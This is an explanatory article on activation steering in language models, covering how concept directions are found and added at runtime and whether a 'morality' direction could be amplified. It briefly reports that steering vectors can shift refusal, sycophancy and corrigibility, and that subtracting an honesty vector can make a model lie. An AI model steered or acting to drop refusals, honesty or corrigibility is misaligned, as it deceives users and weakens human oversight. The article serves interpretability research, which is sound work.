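# Steering AI models along concept directions: can an abstraction such as morality be located and amplified?

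## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction inside a network?

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. In between, it computes long lists of numbers. Many human concepts, such as the sentiment of a film review or a liberal or conservative outlook, seem to correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. Once researchers have found such a direction, they can shift the numbers along it to make the concept stronger or weaker in the model's output.

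Steering needs no retraining and no change to the prompt. Researchers have tried it on truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and personality traits. Morality is a harder target because people disagree about what it includes, and it overlaps with politeness, caution, law and religion. Whether a model has anything worth calling a "morality direction", and whether amplifying it would do any good, depends largely on what it means for a concept to be a direction.

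### How a transformer turns text into vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's list to another's, so the list for "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

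For steering, the important detail is how a layer passes on its result: it adds. Each part of a layer reads the current list, computes an update and adds the update to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total out. For a token at layer $\ell$ it is

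$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the terms in the sum are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

Information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, which makes steering possible. A researcher who adds a vector halfway up the stack makes the same kind of change as an ordinary layer, and every later layer receives the altered sum.

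### Length, direction and the dot product

A list of numbers is also an arrow in space, with a length and a direction. For example, the two-number activation $h = (3, 4)$ has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, by Pythagoras. In this example, the concept is the arrow $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, which has length 1.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: $h \cdot u = 3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$. Because $u$ has length 1, this is also the projection of $h$ onto $u$, which is how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. Dividing by the length of $h$ gives the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$, $4.8 / 5 = 0.96$. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite, so this activation points in nearly the same direction as $u$.

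Steering the model by adding $2u$ to $h$ gives $(4.6, 5.2)$. The projection onto $u$ rises by exactly 2, to 6.8, while the projection onto $w = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which is perpendicular to $u$, stays at 1.4. In this ideal case, a researcher can amplify one concept without changing another.

One reason to look at directions rather than individual numbers is that the individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect the 317th number, for example, to stand for anything. The individual numbers inside the multilayer perceptrons (the "neurons") do have a special status, but even there a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

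### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. It became famous through word vectors, an earlier technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that the vector for "King", minus the vector for "Man", plus the vector for "Woman", is closest to the vector for "Queen". This requires the step from "man" to "woman" to be about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". That shared step is a gender direction, and subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives it. This arithmetic is not always reliable. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a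 larger one.

In a transformer, the activation for a word depends on the text before it, so a direction can represent a property of a whole passage. In a well-known example, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, liken steering to word-vector arithmetic but say that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

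The general claim behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the term popular, and by the count of Lee and colleagues 447 new papers used it in 2025 alone. Chris Olah, one of the authors of the 2022 paper, later decided that its definition had run two ideas together. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) he restated the hypothesis as two properties. Composition as addition means that a network represents the presence of a concept by adding that concept's vector, so that feedback in an informal style comes out as a feedback vector plus an informal-style vector. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger or more certain concept gets a longer vector. If a passage might be about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the Monday vector is short. Together the two properties give

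$$h \approx \alpha_1 \phi_1 + \alpha_2 \phi_2 + \alpha_3 \phi_3 + \dots$$

where each $\phi$ is the fixed direction of one concept and each $\alpha$ is the strength of that concept in the text at hand.

Steering relies on both properties, but neither is guaranteed. If composition is addition, adding a morality vector should add morality, and if intensity is scaling, adding more of the vector should add more of the same thing. Yet Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a single vector that steers a model to four different tasks, one at each of four strengths.

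Still, there are decent reasons to expect a good deal of linear structure. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction, while a more complicated encoding would take several layers to read. They present this efficiency argument partly as intuition. There are also mathematical proofs, but they cover only a model's last layer, whereas experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

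Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis, following Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong form holds that all the concepts a network uses are directions. This is almost certainly false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak form holds only that some concepts are directions. It has a lot of evidence behind it, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the concept isn't one of those represented as directions.

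Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of this kind to name one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. A small network trained on move records from the board game Othello shows why. Researchers tested it with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a concept from activations. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white were right only 62–75% of the time, while those trained to distinguish "my pieces" from "your pieces" were right 99% of the time. The network had represented the board linearly, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong concept. A failed search for morality could also mean that researchers looked for the wrong concept.

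A model may represent one concept as a direction but not another. Work reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that models represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. This difference correlated with how often the pairs occur together in the training data. Researchers therefore have to test whether a given model represents morality as a direction; they can't infer it from the general hypothesis.

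### Superposition, or why directions interfere

A space of 4,000 dimensions has at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a model with activations of that size could represent only 4,000 concepts, which is surely too few for everything language models write about. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

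A high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. If we allow a small cosine between any two directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other a bit when they are present together, but this is usually a minor problem because any given text touches on only a handful of concepts.

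Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed this trade-off in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

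The pentagon also gives a numerical example of interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that neighbouring directions in it are 72° apart, which is a cosine of 0.31. If a feature and one of its neighbours are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the feature's direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the neighbour contributes 0.31.

When more features are present, there are more leaks, and they can add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs if simple linear probes are to read every concept accurately. For $m$ concepts, of which at most $k$ are present at once, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and it isn't possible to manage with many fewer. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of $m$, a model can take on a huge number of extra concepts with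 few extra dimensions. But it also grows with the square of $k$, so doubling the number of concepts that can be present at once takes roughly four times as many dimensions.

The leak also affects steering. Moving an activation one unit along one of the pentagon's directions raises the reading on each neighbouring direction by 0.31. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes concepts that share dimensions incidentally from those that share them because they are related in the data. This second, structural kind of overlap looks like the bigger worry for morality. Fairness, kindness, rule-following and disapproval often appear in the same sentences, so their directions probably point partly the same way, and steering along any one of them would probably shift the others.

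Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can arise in other ways. This doubt matters less for steering, because two directions with a cosine of 0.31 interfere by that much whatever the reason for the overlap.

### Three meanings of "a morality direction"

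Lee and colleagues note that two research groups can use the same word for different concepts. One group studied gender as the step from "king" to "queen", while another studied it as the bias in sentences about a nurse, and the two directions may not match. The risk is greater with morality, since the word covers at least three things that a direction could track.

Suppose a model reads three sentences about a lost wallet: "She handed the wallet in", "She kept the wallet" and "The wallet was brown". A direction for moral content would separate the first two sentences from the third, because it tracks whether a text raises a moral matter. A direction for rightness would separate the first sentence from the second, and would have little to do with the wallet's colour.

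A direction for an ethical theory would track the kind of reasoning in a text, so it might not separate any of these sentences. Kantian ethics judges an act by whether its principle could hold for everyone and whether it treats people as ends and never merely as means. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both hand in the wallet, so they would differ only in their reasons, or in cases where the theories disagree, such as killing one person to save five.

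Psychologists often classify moral content using Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. These foundations describe what people care about, not who is right, so a text can emphasize authority and loyalty and still describe something appalling.

The effect of amplifying a "morality" direction should depend on which of the three meanings it represents. Amplifying moral content should make the model talk more about right and wrong, perhaps in a sermon or a crime story. Amplifying utilitarianism should change the model's verdicts mainly in cases where moral theories conflict. Adding a direction that means "this act is right" while the model assesses a theft might make it judge the theft acceptable. None of these is the same as making the model behave well, which is presumably the goal of most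 people who want "more morality" in an AI system.

### Reading a concept and using it

A probe can predict rightness from a model's activations almost perfectly even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction to judge acts. Later layers read the residual stream by taking dot products with their own directions. If those directions are all orthogonal to the probe's, changing the activation's position along the probe's direction doesn't affect the model's output.

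Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often mix up. The first is that a network forms a representation of a concept, which a probe can read, and the second is that the network uses that representation to produce its output. Probes can support only the first claim. To test the second, a researcher has to change the activation along the concept's direction and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

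Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw finer distinctions in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with six levels of claim that run from "the activation carries some information about the feature" to "this account predicts behaviour in cases it was not fitted to". A successful probe ranks near the bottom, and a successful intervention ranks near the top if it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. If a vector makes a model's answers sound more moral by making them more formal or more timid, the claim about morality is still unproven. Even a successful intervention may identify only part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues stress that a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place, or the only form, in which a model represents refusal.

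A poor result from a probe is not conclusive either. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension, where one raises the value and the other lowers it. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly as long as they are rare. The best linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either feature.

Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that a concept adds to the activation from the vector that reads the concept best, using "cat" and "happy" as examples. The distinction matters when turning a probe into a steering vector. Suppose "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ and "happy" adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. Because the two vectors overlap, projecting onto the cat vector picks up 0.6 from any happy text. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ reads "cat" without this interference, since its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and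 0 with the happy vector.

However, $(1, -0.75)$ is a poor steering vector. It equals about 1.56 times the cat vector minus 0.94 times the happy vector, so adding it to an activation would make the text more about cats and considerably less happy.

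## How is a concept's direction found?

Most researchers find a concept's direction by running a model on texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, then comparing the activations. The two sets of texts usually differ in other ways too, so the direction they find also reflects those differences.

### The standard recipe

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out most of the method under the name linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. Its experiments used Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now very old, but the method is still used. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small model better at mathematics by editing that model's weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this edit, which many commentators had taken for a new kind of programming, was a form of activation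 steering along a direction that Astra had built from contrasting examples.

The first step is to write those examples. For utility, which here means roughly how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, Zou and colleagues used pairs of short scenarios, one better than the other. For honesty, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. Unlike the utility scenarios, which vary what the model reads about, these instructions vary what it does. This difference matters because the direction for lying may differ from the direction for reading about lies.

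In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of extracting a risk-taking vector in four models. They applied each vector while the model answered a questionnaire about its appetite for risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the model's answers were largely separate from those that changed its behaviour. A morality vector built from a model's statements about its own values may therefore change little besides those statements.

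Synthetic examples can work better than real ones for finding a direction. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra edited, tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short synthetic texts, one with repetition and one without, and built the direction from those. Wang and colleagues found this substantially more effective than using the model's real outputs. A real output that loops probably differs from one that doesn't in many other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem.

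The second step is to record activations. A text produces one activation per token at every layer, so the researcher must choose a token. Zou and colleagues usually chose the last one. They placed each scenario in a template that ended with "The happiness of the scenario is". The model's next word then depends on the concept, so information about the concept should be present at that point. Accuracy fell sharply when they left the template out.

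Taking the direction from the token for the word "happiness" also worked, and accuracy then fell less when the prompt included a user's opinion about the answer. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it fell from 78.6% to 76.9% at that token, compared with 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token.

The third step is to compute a vector from the recorded activations at every layer. The fourth is to choose the layer whose vector works best on held-out examples, which played no part in computing it. Zou and colleagues often used 25 held-out examples. In one experiment with TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they instead chose the layer using the same six examples that had produced the vector. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% at that layer and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best.

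Steering at a layer where a concept is easy to read doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour, so it makes more sense to choose the layer by steering at each one and comparing the outputs.

### Three ways to compute the vector

Suppose there are $n$ pairs of examples. Let $h_i^+$ be the activation for the example with the concept in pair $i$, and $h_i^-$ the activation for the example without it. The simplest vector is the difference in means:

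$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^-$$

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, averaging and subtracting gives

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \Delta\alpha\,\phi + \sum_j \Delta\beta_j\,\psi_j$$

where $\phi$ is the direction of the wanted concept and $\Delta\alpha$ is how much stronger that concept is, on average, in the first set. The $\psi_j$ are the directions of all the other concepts, and each $\Delta\beta_j$ is the average difference in one of them. The method assumes that every $\Delta\beta_j$ is zero. Accidental differences do shrink towards zero as the researcher adds examples, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but systematic differences stay the same size.

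The second method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences within pairs, after scaling each difference to length 1:

$$d_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{\lVert h_i^+ - h_i^- \rVert}, \qquad v_{\text{PCA}} = \underset{\lVert v \rVert = 1}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(v \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

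Here $\bar d$ is the average of the differences. If every difference runs from "without" to "with", this average is mostly the concept itself, so subtracting it removes what the researcher is looking for. Zou and colleagues avoided this by pairing examples at random or by reversing the sign of every second difference, either of which keeps the average close to zero.

When texts are paired at random, PCA needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "more" of the concept. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough. But the method assumes that the concept is the biggest source of variation between paired texts, and with so few pairs, a small fraction of runs did much worse than average. Zou and colleagues attribute this to samples where the first principal component captured a superficial feature instead of the concept.

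The third method, a logistic probe, converts an activation into a probability that the concept is present:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled examples get the most accurate probabilities, and the weight vector $w$ then serves as the concept direction. In the textbook case where the two sets of activations form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the ideal weights are

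$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two means and $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, describes the shape of the clouds. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the difference in means away from directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This is good for reading a concept, and it is how a probe for "cat" can end up subtracting "happy".

The probe needs a label for every example and more examples than the other two methods do. An activation in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 5,120 entries. With fewer examples than that, a probe can almost always separate two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random.

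### When the wrong sentences are also the gloomy ones

A toy example shows what happens when one of the $\Delta\beta_j$ isn't zero. Suppose activations have two numbers, the first for wrongness and the second for gloom. The two directions are perpendicular, so superposition plays no part. The researcher writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| He robbed the widow after the funeral. | wrong | (1, 0.9) |
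| She left the injured cyclist in the rain. | wrong | (1, 0.7) |
| She waited for the bus. | not wrong | (0, 0.3) |
| He fed the ducks in the sunshine. | not wrong | (0, 0.1) |

The average of the wrong sentences is $(1, 0.8)$ and the average of the others is $(0, 0.2)$. The difference in means is $(1, 0.6)$, so steering with it adds 0.6 units of gloom for every unit of wrongness.

The other methods have the same problem. If the researcher pairs the first sentence with the fourth and the second with the third, and reverses one of the two differences, PCA gives a vector in the direction of $(1, 0.58)$. If the researcher forgets to reverse a difference, PCA gives $(-0.50, 0.86)$, which is mostly gloom, because the two pairs differ from each other mainly in how gloomy they are. A logistic probe with no penalty on large weights converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the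 two sets, which is $(1, 0.4)$.

A new sentence about a cheerful theft lies at $(1, 0)$, and one about a very sad but blameless funeral lies at $(0, 2)$. Their dot products with the difference in means are 1 and 1.2, so the funeral scores higher on the "wrongness" vector than the theft.

Testing on held-out sentences of the same kind would not expose the mistake. All three vectors separate the four sentences perfectly, but the pure gloom direction, $(0, 1)$, does too. Writing a thousand more sentences like these would not help either, because the averages would stay the same.

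Adding examples that break the link between wrongness and gloom does help. Suppose the researcher adds two cheerful sentences about wrongs, at $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, 0.3)$, and two gloomy but innocent sentences, at $(0, 0.9)$ and $(0, 0.7)$. The averages for the wrong and innocent groups become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, and their difference is $(1, 0)$, which is pure wrongness. But a researcher can only balance the examples for confounds they have thought of. For morality, the confounds would include at least mood, politeness, formality, legality and religious language.

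### Reading utility and changing it

Zou and colleagues compared five ways of computing a direction for utility in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Three were the difference in means, PCA and logistic regression. The fourth, K-means, sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's. The fifth, prompt difference, subtracts the activation for the word "Hate" from the activation for "Love", without using any scenarios.

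The researchers tested each direction in three ways. The correlation test measured how well the direction picked out the better of two scenarios. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction's vector added and once with it subtracted. A trial succeeded if a separate sentiment model gave the continuation with the vector added the higher score. For the removal test, they subtracted each activation's projection onto the direction and measured how far accuracy fell.

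Logistic regression read utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting its vector hardly changed the model's continuations. The difference in means did best across the three tests combined (reading, manipulation and removal), and PCA and K-means also had clear effects in all three. Prompt difference did well at reading and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model must also have encoded the information elsewhere.

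Logistic regression's failure is consistent with the distinction between the vector that is best for detecting a concept and the vector that the concept adds to the model's activations. The ranking of the other methods is less certain because the judge in the manipulation test measured sentiment. A vector that mixed utility with cheerfulness would have scored at least as well as a pure utility vector, and "Love" minus "Hate" is already close to a sentiment vector.

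More recent work on abstract concepts finds a smaller gap between the two methods. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours, including flattery (sycophancy), willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and willingness to accept correction (corrigibility). They measured success as the rise in the share of answers that showed the wanted behaviour. The difference in means beat the probe on three behaviours, tied on two and lost on one. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, because with 50 test prompts per behaviour, a single prompt changes the score by 2 percentage points. The low success rates are more striking. The difference in means scored between 2% and 38%, and neither method got above 34% on five of the six behaviours.

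Writing the examples differently doesn't seem to be enough to make steering vectors reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely from one input to the next and were often the opposite of what was intended.

Researchers can also compute a new vector for each input. Zou and colleagues ran each TruthfulQA question under two opposite instructions, to be truthful and to be untruthful, and steered with the difference between the two sets of activations. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%, while a fixed vector reached 42.4%. The method took more than three times the computation, and it relies on the model already responding sensibly to the two instructions.

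### Directions that need no contrasting examples

A sparse autoencoder produces a whole dictionary of directions at once, and a researcher then searches the dictionary for the concept. It is a small network that takes in an activation $h$, converts it into a much longer list $a$, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

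Here $f$ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Training pushes $\hat h$ toward $h$ while keeping most entries of $a$ at zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is one direction, usually called a feature. The autoencoder that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet was a feature of this kind.

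Training the dictionary takes a lot of text but no labels. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) automates the choice of features by scoring each one by how close its meaning is to a text about the desired topic, then strengthening those that match. Preparing to steer small models this way took 62 seconds, compared with 334 seconds for fine-tuning. The method suits a topic such as medicine. For morality, it would probably find features for moral content in general, since texts about right and texts about wrong are both on the topic.

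Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder relies on the concept having its own entry in the dictionary, which it may not have. Zhao and colleagues note that a concept can be spread over several features, and that the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to identify which features matter for behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

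Zhao and colleagues therefore used the dictionary to clean up contrasting examples rather than to replace them. They kept only the features whose average activation differed most between the two sets, rebuilt the activations from those features, and took the difference in means. With the best setting for each behaviour, the success rate rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 14% to 18% for corrigibility, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. These figures overstate the gains, because the best setting differed between behaviours and was known only after the test.

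The filter also wouldn't help with the gloomy sentences. It discards features that differ little between the two sets, so it would keep gloom, which differs a lot.

### Single neurons

The neurons inside a multilayer perceptron offer a ready-made dictionary. The output of a multilayer perceptron is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n$$

where $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ fires and $w_n$ is a fixed vector. Every neuron is thus already a small steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often fires on unrelated inputs.

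Two studies from November 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

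*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons did have several unrelated roles, which partly supports the older view.

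To steer the model, a researcher adds $w_n$ to the residual stream whether or not the neuron would have fired. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside the model into words the model is likely to produce. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods and required no extra training or labels.

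Most neurons have little effect on the answer to any given question. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous online project, increased and then decreased the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

Choosing a neuron by its description works best when the concept has an obvious word. The name "John" has one, but rightness might show up as "fair", "honest", "allowed" or nothing in particular. Makwana (2026) found the same limit in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, when he used the J-lens in reverse to turn a few words into a steering vector for Qwen3-1.7B. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words couldn't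 clearly represent. Morality looks much more like the complex behaviours, though this was one person's experiment on one small model.

### Vectors learned by gradient descent

All the methods so far look for a vector inside the model and hope that it will steer. A researcher can instead search directly for a vector that steers. They start with an arbitrary vector $v$, add it to the activations, check how probable the model now makes a set of desired responses, and adjust $v$ a little to make them more probable. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network itself, works out each adjustment, but here the network's own parameters stay fixed. A typical quantity to minimise is

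$$L(v) = -\sum_i \log P_v(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the desired response and $P_v$ the probability under steering. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the steered model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise that. In preference-trained versions each prompt comes with a wanted and an unwanted response, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second.

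Hewitt argues that vectors learned this way steer better than differences in means, preserve the quality of the text and cause less interference between concepts. He cites preference-based work by Cao and colleagues (2024) and by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), along with his own *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Better steering is unsurprising, since these are the only vectors here whose training rewards it. They can also need very little data. Researchers have trained a vector on a single example and found that it worked on many other inputs.

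One objection to a learned vector is that it might be artificial, unrelated to anything the model uses on its own. Hewitt replies that averages are no more natural, because the mean of many activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is a strange object too, and nobody has defined what would make a vector natural. He has a point, but the difference in means at least comes from activations that the model produced while reading ordinary text, whereas a learned vector only has to satisfy a condition on the model's output.

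Hewitt's experiments show that good steering on the training task is poor evidence that a vector stands for a concept. In addition to the vector that steers for four tasks at four strengths, he trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for a third, unrelated one. He set out to produce this result, so ordinary learned vectors may not behave this way.

A learned vector is probably the best choice for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is among the weakest for finding where the model represents morality. It also depends on the desired responses, just as a difference in means depends on its sentences. If the more moral responses are also more polite, gradient descent can raise their probability through politeness. Somebody also has to decide which responses are more moral, so a Kantian and a utilitarian who disagree about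 a case will train different vectors.

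## How is a direction amplified while a model runs, and how well does it work?

Once researchers have a vector for a concept, they can amplify the concept by adding the vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs. This takes a few lines of code, and switching the code off restores the original model.

### Adding, removing and exaggerating a concept

The basic operation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

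where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ a number that the researcher chooses. The code usually repeats the addition for every new token the model writes. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

A negative $\alpha$ can overshoot, though. Subtracting enough of an honesty vector can make a model lie, which is different from making honesty irrelevant to what it writes. To take a concept out, researchers remove the activation's component along the vector:

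$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the earlier two-number example, the activation $(3, 4)$ extends 4.8 along the direction $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting $4.8u$ leaves $(-0.84, 1.12)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, subtract the component along the concept direction only when it is positive, so an activation that already points away from the concept stays unchanged.

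Zou and colleagues also describe an operation that depends on the sign of the dot product:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \text{sign}(h \cdot v)\, v$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and the direction $u$, this moves $(3, 4)$ to $(4.6, 5.2)$ and $(-3, -4)$ to $(-4.6, -5.2)$. It exaggerates whatever the model already represents. With a rightness direction, plain addition would push both a theft and a rescue towards "right", whereas the sign-dependent version would push the theft further towards "wrong". That is arguably closer to what people mean by amplifying moral judgement. But this works only if zero is the neutral point. If nearly every activation at a layer has a positive dot product with $v$, it does the same as plain addition.

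### Which layer, and which tokens?

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically had a clear effect in only one or a few layers. Presumably the model has not yet computed the concept in the early layers and no longer uses it in the late ones. Researchers find the right layer by trial and error.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) steered four small models to follow formatting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lower case, without showing them the instructions. They computed each vector as the average difference in activations between requests with the instruction and the same requests without it. They tried a range of layers on held-out requests, checked that the text remained fluent, and did not steer if no layer helped. Steering raised the share of answers in the right format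 from about 10% to about 30%.

The vector for JSON made the model more likely to produce curly brackets and the word "json". The vector for answering in Urdu made it more likely to produce "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are associated with Urdu but aren't Urdu.

Stolfo and colleagues steered at every token because models tend to drift away from instructions as they write. Steering on the question as well as the answer may not matter much. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering on both with steering on the answer alone and saw no substantial difference.

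Researchers can also steer several layers at once, but the changes interact because changing an early layer affects the later ones. Zou and colleagues dealt with this by starting at the earliest layer and recomputing each vector after changing the layers before it.

### How strong is a push?

On its own, $\alpha$ says very little about how hard a researcher is pushing. The effect depends on the length of the vector and on the length of the activation it joins. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the relative strength,

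$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ stands for the typical length of an activation at that layer.

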